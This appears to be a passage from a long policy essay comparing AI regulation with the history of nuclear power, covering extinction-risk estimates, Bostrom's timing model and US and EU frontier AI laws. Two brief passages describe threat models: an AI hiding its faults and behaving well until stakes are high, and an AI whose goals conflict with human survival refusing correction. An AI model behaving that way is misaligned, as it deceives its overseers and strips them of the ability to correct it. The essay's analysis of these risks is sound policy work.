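Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and that it may be better off without the most powerful AI if the risk can't be eliminated. These findings reverse only if they assume that wellbeing can rise without limit. So a weaker form of Alexander's conclusion holds without Kelly's logarithm, namely that economic growth alone doesn't justify a risk of several percent. None of these models implies that society should give up a technology with a one-in-a-million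 chance of disaster.

Refusing to build AI also carries a risk, since something else might destroy a civilisation that AI could have saved. Alexander partly agrees. He finds it depressing to imagine people never trying to build AI and dying of something else a century or two later. But the usual estimates make AI the larger danger for now. According to Growiec and Prettner, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at one in six, with about 10 percentage points of that due to AI and about 7 to all other causes combined. Even if AI eliminated all the other risks, it would still add more risk this century than it removed.

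Users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the risk of human extinction at 5 percent in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. They may be too optimistic, because no one would be alive to score a wrong prediction of survival.

The comparison changes over a longer period. Most of the risk from AI would probably come once, when people first build systems they can't control, but the risk of nuclear war or an engineered plague continues every year. If those dangers stay at 7 percent a century, they have about a 30 percent chance of killing everyone within five centuries. This is a good argument against giving up AI forever, but a weak one against delaying it for several years.

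Another objection is that nobody has to bet everything at once. Developers release one model, see what happens and then build a stronger one, which is close to what Kelly recommends. No model released so far has come anywhere near killing everyone. But the later bets are larger, and the earlier ones may not reveal how dangerous the later ones are. If a faulty AI could hide its faults, as Alexander fears, it might behave well until the stakes were high, and a run of successful releases would be misleading. Gradual development is therefore safer only if somebody can test the models reliably along the way.

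Small risks also add up. If each of ten generations of AI had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60 percent.

### Estimates of AI risk

Alexander's 50–50 odds were only an illustration. If the real chance that AI kills everyone is one in a billion, AI belongs in the same category as vaccination, and the nuclear analogy holds.

Published estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand. In Growiec and Prettner's list, the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave the lowest, under 0.01 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for decades, gave the highest, over 95 percent. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent. Elon Musk gave 10 to 20 percent. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI, gave about 20 and 50 percent.

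A large 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

These people were estimating the chances of different outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Most people might survive such an outcome. Bengio was also talking about a catastrophe, which needn't mean extinction.

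Some newer figures add little. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave an average of 50.5 percent, but people who attend such events are probably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question as the researchers. The models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

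Growiec and Prettner show how easily someone can arrive at a figure like Bengio's 20 percent. They divide the path to disaster into steps. AI that can do all human work has to arrive and take over the important decisions. Then either its goals conflict with human survival from the start, or they come to conflict later and it refuses correction. Someone who knows nothing about these steps might give each a 50 percent chance, which makes the total about 19 percent. Bengio may have much better reasons for his estimate, but readers can't tell from the number alone how much he knows.

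Growiec and Prettner also cite *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey that found AI experts split between seeing AI as a tool that people can control and seeing it as an agent that they can't. The disagreement came partly from differences in how familiar the experts were with the main arguments about AI safety.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts the usual story that an AI will improve itself until nobody can stop it. He wrote after AI had solved several famous mathematical problems and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had accused the company and OpenAI of risking human extinction. Klainerman accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of their own software. But people set the goals and direct the work, and he thinks a process that sustains itself without them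 would be a completely different achievement. He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory, where chemists have produced many of a living cell's components but can't assemble one. He also argues that optimising for a fixed goal doesn't produce new concepts such as calculus or evolution.

If Klainerman is right, a sudden runaway is less likely and people have more time to react. But AI doesn't have to improve on its own to be dangerous, because thousands of engineers are already improving it. It also wouldn't have to invent anything comparable to calculus to escape its developers' control or help someone design a virus.

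Suppose a rule delays advanced AI by one year and reduces the chance that it kills everyone by a tenth, for example from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. About 62 million people die every year. If AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, 620,000 people would die because of the delay, and if it would prevent 10 percent, 6.2 million would.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Similar to the estimate of | Lives the rule saves on average | Worth 620,000 lives? | Worth 6.2 million lives? |
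|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | LeCun | 80,000 | No | No |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters | 3 million | Yes | No |
| 5% | Median AI researcher | 40 million | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | Bengio | 160 million | Yes | Yes |

The rule saves more lives than it loses once the probability of extinction exceeds about 0.08 percent if the delay causes 620,000 deaths, or about 0.8 percent if it causes 6.2 million. So a person doesn't need to find extinction likely to favour such a rule, but LeCun is consistent in opposing it. The table leaves out future generations, whose interests would favour the rule at still lower probabilities. It also assumes that the rule makes AI safer. A rule that only delayed AI would do nothing but harm in every row.

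In 2023, Aaronson said he might accept up to a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in return for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. The median AI researcher's estimate of that chance is more than twice as high. But Aaronson was imagining only a reward of knowledge, and he might accept a higher risk for cures to diseases.

### Known hazards and unknown ones

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who later co-wrote *Fission for Algorithms*, pointed out in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023) that scientists have studied nuclear catastrophe carefully since the Manhattan Project. They know what a chain reaction is and can trace how one failure leads to another. By contrast, she saw no scientific basis for saying how or when an AI with general human-level abilities would appear, if it ever does. She therefore regarded extinction by AI as a hypothetical risk that was distracting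 governments from real ones.

Khlaaf wanted AI companies to apply nuclear-style safety engineering to the systems they already sell. In a nuclear plant, regulators check everything down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into large ones. Her example was a minor software bug that contributed to the 2003 blackout across the northeastern United States. She argued that if companies can't stop their present models from discriminating or helping with cyberattacks, they can hardly expect to control something more powerful.

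Khlaaf also accused OpenAI of inconsistency. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed licences for very capable future models while complaining that the European Union's AI Act would over-regulate existing ones. She opposed a general licensing scheme because AI uses the same kinds of software and hardware as everything else, so a licence could cover far too much.

Like Alexander, Khlaaf rejects the simple comparison between AI and reactors, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks AI is worse because the possible loss has no limit, while she thinks the talk of extinction is unfounded because nobody can calculate the risk. She and her co-author Sofia Guerra both support nuclear power, according to the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*.

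It isn't obvious whether an incalculable risk calls for less caution or more. One argument for less is that people can imagine disasters from almost any technology, and antinuclear activists imagined plenty. If a story without evidence were enough to stop a technology, nobody could ever build anything new. Governments also have limited time and money, and there is a good case for spending them on problems that are already hurting people.

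But not knowing a probability is different from knowing that it is low. If someone thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01 percent, 1 percent or 20 percent, their average estimate is 7 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the highest figure. When the possible loss is this large, uncertainty usually increases the expected loss. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from equipment records, but nobody has comparable records for an AI more capable than any yet built, so low estimates of AI risk also lack a basis.

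On balance, Khlaaf's contrast is a reason for caution about AI, but not the kind of caution that made reactors expensive. A regulator who doesn't know what makes an AI model safe can't write the equivalent of a rule about the thickness of a containment wall, and a long list of detailed requirements might cost a lot and protect nobody. Tests, incident reports and inspections make more sense at this stage because they help regulators learn what makes a model safe. They would also help with the present harms that concern Khlaaf.

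### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Caution about AI can also harm people. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI kills the people it would have saved is crude, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a careful version of it. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear that AI could end humanity. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that people alive today may have good reason to accept a large risk that it will.

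Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, while critics often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of illness and old age, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine changes completely. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could bring about that change.

In his first calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with the death rate of that age, they would live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

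The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent, and if it added one year, still a major achievement for medicine, the limit would be a little over 2 percent. Jones similarly finds that the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when AI halves the death rate as well as speeding up growth, because longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra wealth does.

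Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting lowers the chance of disaster, but about one person in 40 dies during that year. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly improvement in safety is worth less than those lives. If AI launched today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the best delay by Bostrom's formula is about eight months. People should then launch it, with a remaining risk of nearly 19 percent. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the best delay is a little over nine years.

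The best delay is somewhat longer in more realistic versions of the model, which account for the fact that people may care less about years in the distant future and that most wouldn't toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But the delays mostly stay under ten years unless AI starts out extremely dangerous and safety research is rather slow. The right date also differs from person to person, because someone who is old or seriously ill has less time to wait for safety research than a healthy 20-year-old.

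These short delays come from counting only people already alive. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder asks how humanity as a whole can best survive, so ordinary deaths don't count and the risk of waiting is that something else wipes out civilisation first. Ord's figures imply that the chance of this is about 7 percent a century, or 0.07 percent a year, compared with the 2.5 percent annual death rate for individuals in Bostrom's model. At that rate, with the same 20 percent starting risk and the same safety progress, the best delay is about 32 years instead of eight months. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking.

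In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects strongly to Bostrom's leaving out future generations. He counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, but he calls the new paper's policy conclusions reckless. He also thinks Bostrom misjudges what living people want. He says most of them would find it absurd to accept a 20 percent, or even a 1 percent, chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

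Haggstrom is right that consent matters, because no calculation can determine who may take the risk. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a few companies and governments would decide for everybody whether to take the risks of AI. Growiec and Prettner add that the people who run those companies seem unusually willing to take risks.

Bostrom says that he has looked at only one part of the question and that his results don't support any particular policy by themselves. If he had to reduce them to advice, it would be "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means developing the technology quickly and then being ready to pause before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it, so a pause of a few months at that point could be more useful than years of waiting now.

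Bostrom's advice fits a reactor's operating licence better than its construction permit, because the important check comes after the developer has built the system. But he is wary of having governments do the checking. He thinks a leading developer could pause on its own with fewer side effects, provided it was far enough ahead of its rivals. In theory, requiring models to meet a safety standard before release might be better than a ban, but he doubts that officials could define the standard precisely enough.

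He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. A government might impose it too early, when it achieves little, and find that nobody will agree to another one when it matters. Military projects might continue in secret, or a temporary halt might become permanent. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some apply more strongly to a worldwide ban than to a short delay before release.

### What plays the part of coal

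The case against nuclear caution depends on the harm done by the coal that utilities burned instead. Anyone making the same case about AI has to identify something that does comparable harm while AI is delayed.

Disease and ageing are the obvious counterparts to coal, and they kill far more people than coal ever did. But a reactor replaces coal power unit for unit, while nobody knows how many deaths a year of AI progress prevents. Bostrom himself expects that even very advanced AI would take time to lower death rates, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. If clinical trials are holding a treatment back, getting the AI a year earlier may not save anyone.

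The loss also depends on what the rule covers. A rule on frontier AI needn't stop anyone from using existing models or from building specialised ones to find drugs and read scans. Patients would then lose only what the delayed model could have done for them beyond what those tools can do. That loss could be small, or enormous if only a superintelligence can cure ageing. A utility that gave up its reactor had no similar way to keep most of the benefit.

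Less careful AI developers resemble coal plants in one respect, because they could take customers from more careful ones. If a strict rule makes careful companies fall behind, people may buy models from a company or country that tests them less. The rule would then have replaced a safer product with a more dangerous one, as nuclear rules did when they led to more coal plants. The harm from a careless developer's model, unlike the harm from coal smoke, might have no limit, so this is a serious argument against rules that cover only some developers, but not against a rule that all the leading developers have to follow.

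Regulation that slows AI could leave humanity more exposed to other threats, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, if AI would help to prevent them. But AI can also make those threats worse, for example by helping someone design a virus, so it isn't clear whether slowing it would raise or lower the overall risk.

In the 1970s, defenders of nuclear power could say what would happen without reactors, because coal plants were already running. An opponent of a particular AI rule would have a similarly strong case if they could name a treatment that the rule would delay and show that no existing model could produce it. Andreessen and Bostrom argue from the total number of deaths in the world, which sets an upper limit on the deaths delay could cause but doesn't show how many any actual rule would cause.

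## Whether AI rules could stall AI in the same way

In a literal repeat of the nuclear story, governments would keep changing the rules for AI, so developers would have to stop large training runs halfway. The resulting models would cost so much that employers would go back to hiring people. Governments would eventually repeal the rules, but by then the engineers would have moved on to other work and nobody would know how to build a large language model at a reasonable price.

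Hardly anyone who uses the nuclear analogy expects AI to stall exactly as nuclear power did. They usually make the looser claim that regulation did much of the damage to nuclear power and could do a lot of damage to AI too. The construction record partly supports the claim about nuclear power. But rules can harm an industry without stalling it. Drug regulators make companies prove that a new medicine works before selling it. This adds years, and patients sometimes die because of the delay, yet the drug industry is profitable and keeps producing new medicines. Someone who worries about slower AI progress could probably learn more from drug approval than from nuclear power.

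The premise of like effect makes a stronger claim, which depends on whether AI has the features that made reactors easy to stall.

### Training runs and building sites

American reactors took an average of 9.3 years to build and earned nothing until they were finished. Training a frontier model usually takes a few months, in data centres the developer can then use for other work. If the rules changed once every two years, a reactor's builders would face four or five changes during construction, while a four-month training run would have about a one in six chance of facing one.

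Changing an AI model is also usually cheaper than changing a reactor. Reactor builders had to tear out finished work, but an AI developer can often add a test or a filter without retraining the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can update it for every customer at once. Some changes would still be expensive. If a new rule banned certain material from the training data, such as instructions for making viruses, a developer might have to repeat the whole training run. And nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

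According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra around the start of October 2026 because the model failed the company's own safety tests. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by mid-November. A utility that abandoned a finished reactor could not have opened a better one within two months.

However, waiting for approval may hurt AI developers more than it hurt utilities. A reactor can sell electricity for 60 years, so a three-month delay equals about 0.4 percent of its working life. If better models make an AI model obsolete after a year, the same delay takes away a quarter of the time it has to earn money. The loss is smaller if all the leading developers have to wait, because its replacements will also be late. But a review that delayed one company and not its rivals could seriously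 harm that company within weeks.

Frontier AI developers also keep changing their models. Vogtle's owners had to keep amending their licence because the plant's design was unfinished. *Radical Optionality* points out that under the EU's AI Act it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one, with all the duties that follow. If a licence covered only one version of a model, its developer might need permission for an update every few weeks, and in that respect AI would be easier to stall than nuclear power was.

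Data centres are more like reactors. They stand on fixed sites, take years to plan and build, and need permits and a lot of electricity. Local opponents could delay them much as opponents delayed nuclear plants. But rules on land and power lines are separate from AI safety rules, so repealing every AI safety law wouldn't connect a data centre to the grid any sooner.

### Substitutes and skills

Utilities could easily give up on reactors because they could build coal plants instead, but the alternative to an AI model is often a person, who costs much more. If a model does a job for $5 that a worker would do for $100, few customers would go back to the worker because a rule doubled the model's price to $10. So safety rules are unlikely to make AI uncompetitive with human labour, at least in work that AI already does well.

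Less regulated models are a more dangerous substitute. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it was among the world's best reasoning models. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. A customer can switch to a model like that in an afternoon, so strict American rules could ruin American developers while AI kept improving elsewhere. That would be a serious loss for the United States, but nuclear power stalled differently, because a factory in Ohio couldn't buy its electricity from France. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by applying their rules to every model sold in the country, as the EU does, but that won't stop people from downloading foreign models.

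Vogtle also suffered because few of its workers had ever built a reactor. Engineers would probably retain AI know-how better through a short interruption, because much of it is in code and published papers and they would still be running and repairing existing models. A halt of many years might break up the teams that train frontier models, especially if researchers moved abroad, but no AI law now in force comes close to requiring such a halt.

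AI companies also have growing demand and eager investors, whereas utilities in the mid-1970s had too little demand and too little money to absorb new costs. Politics can still unsettle AI investors. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, connects a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares with the Democratic victory in the November midterm elections. But a few days of share prices are weak evidence of what regulation will cost, and Anthropic still completed a record public offering two weeks later.

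### What four AI laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws on frontier AI. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
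| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Test models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents to the regulator | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

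California counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25, a tenth of California's threshold, so its law can cover smaller models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the details of New York's law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first of its kind in any state.

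The fines in California and New York are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million.

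*Radical Optionality* says the state laws mostly require documents like those the big developers were already publishing voluntarily. A company still has to pay people to write the documents, follow them and investigate incidents. If that takes 20 employees at a total cost of $400,000 each, the $8 million bill would be 1.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties and 0.04 percent for one with $20 billion in revenue. NuScale, by comparison, spent more than $500 million to get its reactor design certified before it had sold any reactors.

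The revenue thresholds in these state laws exempt start-ups from the most demanding duties. Critics of regulation often say that paperwork protects big companies from small ones, and Reason quotes Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who admitted in 2018 that a larger company "just has the resources" to comply with extra rules while a start-up may struggle. That is a good objection to many technology laws, but the exemption makes it weaker against these.

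The EU's law is the most burdensome of the four. Developers can show that they comply by following its Code of Practice, which requires a detailed safety framework and a separate report on each model. The Code also invokes a version of the precautionary principle that weighs the downsides of acting against those of doing nothing. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a dangerous model or take it off the market. The NRC can similarly shut down an unsafe plant, but a reactor's owner also needs permission to start it, while a company can sell its AI model until the Commission acts.

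So the nuclear record gives little reason to think that these laws, as they stand, will stall AI. The three American laws lack nearly everything that made reactor rules expensive. Developers don't have to wait for an official decision before releasing a finished product, and in California and New York they mostly set their own safety standards. A more reasonable complaint would be that such laws are too weak to make AI much safer.

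### The fight over state laws

Many opponents of AI regulation worry more about having a different law in each state than about any single law. Adam Thierer made this case in written testimony to Congress in September 2025 (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*). He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending around the country, including nearly 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He argued that companies selling nationwide would have to obey the strictest state, so one or two large states would end up making policy for the whole country.

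A bill isn't a law, though, and most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier safety. *Radical Optionality* calls the fear of a burdensome patchwork reasonable but, for now, "almost purely hypothetical". The three state laws on frontier AI are also similar enough that a company could probably use much the same safety framework for all of them. A company that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents will usually meet California's too.

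Congress had not passed any law overriding state AI rules by the end of November 2026. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such rules from a budget bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law can implicitly override laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither a president nor the commission has the authority to cancel a state law.

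State legislators have mostly kept regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were doing so increasingly often despite the president's warning.

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. An earlier draft from the same two members would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November Trahan proposed a weaker override, under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Her version now has a better chance because Democrats will control both chambers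 of Congress from January. It would leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place.

### One federal regulator

People who want a single national set of AI rules can also cite nuclear history. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), by Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, praises the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 for putting commercial nuclear power under a single federal regulator. They say this framework helped America innovate and lead safely for generations. They want similarly clear, central rules for AI so that the United States can compete with China.

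Federal law did help the nuclear industry in its early years. The government had a monopoly on reactors until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to enter the business. Utilities in Illinois and Georgia could also buy the same reactor without meeting two sets of radiation standards.

But the United States had a single federal safety regulator during both the boom in orders and the collapse, so having one can't explain the difference. Central regulation also makes a single mistake or setback more damaging. When the Calvert Cliffs ruling held up the AEC's licensing, builders had no other regulator to turn to.

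In 1983 the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but it let California keep its ban on new nuclear plants because the state had justified the ban on economic grounds. The FRONTIER Act could leave states a similar opening. It would preserve their general laws and their rules for companies that use AI, so a state might restrict a model without formally regulating its developer.

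The 1954 Act is an awkward model for anyone who wants light rules, since the AEC licensed every power reactor. It also differs from the moratorium proposed in 2025, which would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. According to *Radical Optionality*, Congress has never done that with an emerging technology. In the past it has decided how to regulate a technology before overriding the states.

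### Proposals that resemble nuclear licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate committee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. But in 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make developers get government approval before they release a model.

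The idea came back in 2026 with stronger political support. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that Reuters had learned of from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators include John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, so the bill is a serious attempt to pass a law. As of mid-September, they were still arguing about who would run the safety tests and had not published the text.

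Under the draft as Reuters described it, officials could stop a release, but a company might not need their approval for every model. If the agency has to object within, say, 30 days, it can't hold up a release for long by being slow, but if the company has to wait for approval, every delay at the agency holds up the release, including delays that have nothing to do with safety.

If AI models needed government approval, a staff shortage alone could stall AI. Suppose an agency can review ten models a year and developers submit twenty. The backlog would grow by ten models a year, so a model submitted after three years would wait another three for a decision and be obsolete by then. This could happen even if every rule were reasonable and nobody disliked AI. The NRC had a large staff of nuclear engineers, but governments have trouble hiring AI experts, who can earn far more in industry.

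Developers waiting for approval to release a model could keep training new ones, unless training also required permission. A fixed six-month review would then delay each release by six months without slowing research much, as long as developers could pay for the next model before the last one earned anything. That is closer to drug approval than to the nuclear stall, though the delays would still matter to anyone who could have used the model in the meantime.

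David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and made a widely reported comparison between AI and nuclear power in The Atlantic. The passages that news outlets quoted are about how AI companies should work, although Chen's *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) presents the comparison as a call for regulation. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and was no longer careful enough for what it was building. He wanted AI companies to have layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake "does not open a door to disaster" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). He also mentioned aviation as a model. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers.

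A company could adopt those habits without a licence. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, demands similar habits of reactor operators, though it is not a government agency. Robinson's advice would still slow AI companies down, because planning takes time. He partly intends this, since he thinks they are moving too fast.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 specifically to slow AI. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The nuclear analogy is a warning about stalling a technology by accident, so it won't persuade people who want to stop superintelligence on purpose. They disagree with those who make the analogy about the danger and about whether a country can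 deliberately halt a technology. The analogy applies better to the list of precursor traits. If officials interpreted the list broadly or kept adding to it, the ban could cover useful systems that the bill's sponsors never meant to stop.

### Whether light rules would stay light

The best reply from defenders of the nuclear analogy is that reactor rules also started out light, then multiplied in the 1970s. A utility executive in 1965 could have correctly seen nothing to worry about in the existing rules and still been badly wrong about the industry's future. On this view, SB 53's low compliance cost hardly matters, because the law gives the state officials, definitions and reporting duties that later governments can build on.

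The American state laws give this reply some support. Within about a year, California gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, New York set the limit at 72 hours, and Illinois added yearly audits. *Radical Optionality* agrees that regulation tends to be "stickier" than people expect.

But lawmakers have also cut AI rules back, sometimes before they took effect. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $30 million, but the governor had the maximum reduced to $3 million before signing it. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on giving people notice. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the 2024 law, which shows how hard companies and federal officials can push back, although that law was more about discrimination than catastrophic risk. President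 Biden's plan to collect safety information from frontier developers ended after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. At the moment AI companies seem better able to resist new rules than utilities were in the 1970s, though a deadly accident could change that quickly.

*Radical Optionality* is meant to answer this worry. Winter and Bullock think a government that knows little about AI will probably regulate it badly in an emergency, and too harshly. So they would spend almost any amount of public money now to learn about the technology. They want companies to report test results to the government confidentially, independent auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, and employees to be able to warn officials of serious dangers without losing their jobs. They also want more money for government testing. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the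 funding of its American counterpart, and they think even Britain spends far too little.

They say these measures would cost developers very little. By their account, Biden's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies each to email the government every few months. This understates the work a little, since someone has to run the tests the email describes, but the large developers were already running many of them.

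Their recommendation that officials be able to change rules quickly fits the nuclear record less well, because reactor builders suffered badly from rules that kept changing. They want this flexibility because fixed definitions go out of date. SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months of the veto DeepSeek produced one of the world's best models for much less. Changing rules are less of a problem for AI because training runs are short, but a developer still needs to know what standard its model will have to meet when it is finished.

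Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. For instance, a legislature could decide now that stricter security will apply to any model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Developers would know the requirement years ahead, and if no such model ever appeared, the rule would cost them almost nothing. Lawmakers could protect developers further by letting them finish a model under the rules in force when its training began, unless officials found a new and serious danger.

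They concede that a government with more expertise and better information might regulate more than it should, and they rely on elected officials to restrain it. That isn't much of a guarantee, because Congress oversaw the AEC and the NRC throughout the years when reactor costs were rising. But a government kept ignorant could still impose strict rules after a disaster, and the people writing them would know less about AI.

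Audits are the most likely route from today's light rules to something like a reactor licence. An auditor who only checks whether a company has kept its own promises can't hold up a release. If lawmakers later let auditors decide whether those promises are good enough, the standard could rise every year, as radiation protection did at plants that kept doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) with no clear stopping point. If lawmakers then barred companies from releasing models that failed an audit, they would have created a licensing system without explicitly deciding to. They could guard against this by limiting by law what an auditor may demand and how long an audit may take.

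## Nuclear power as evidence that a technology can be halted

Some people who want AI slowed or stopped tell the same history of nuclear power as their opponents, and often share their regret that it stalled. They take this history as proof that a country can hold back a technology even when people expect it to transform the world.

### An observer in 1978

Jeffrey Heninger begins *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, by imagining an American in 1978 being told that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. People expected nuclear power to be the energy source of the future, so the American might have guessed that the cause would be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. None of these happened. In Heninger's account, the NRC kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer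 worth building. This probably slowed economic growth somewhat, but other industries kept innovating.

The prediction is false as stated, because dozens of reactors opened in the 1980s. Heninger admits in a footnote that the dates are not quite fair. But between 1978 and 2013, no American company started building a reactor that it later finished, which would have surprised the observer nearly as much.

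Heninger argues against people who think that giving up AI would end in disaster. Scott Alexander, for example, gave a more than 50 percent chance that without AI, people will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century. Heninger thinks Alexander is making the observer's mistake. He says that pandemics and stagnation are real problems, but nowhere near likely enough to justify accepting the 20 percent chance that Alexander himself gives of AI destroying the world.

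The thought experiment does show that a society can lose one promising industry without collapsing. But Heninger relies as heavily as Thierer does on the premise that regulation caused nuclear power to stall. If weak demand and lack of money ended the reactor boom, American history is weaker evidence of what rules can do to an industry with eager customers.

Italy is a better example for him because voters made the decision there. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger's case study of nuclear power, describes how Italy shut its four plants by 1990, after the referendum that followed Chernobyl. A later government planned new reactors, but 94 percent of voters rejected them in 2011. Italy remained an ordinary democracy throughout, and it could import electricity from France, much of it nuclear.

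### Other technologies people have resisted

Heninger lists other cases. Opposition from scientists and activists has blocked research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), although no law explicitly forbids it. Medical regulators have nearly eliminated trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. No country openly has a biological weapons programme, though the Soviet Union kept developing such weapons after signing a treaty against them. Heninger also includes the Ming dynasty's decision in the early 1400s to stop its treasure fleets, which he thinks delayed colonialism by about 50 years. Cochrane had used the same decision as an example of foolish fear.

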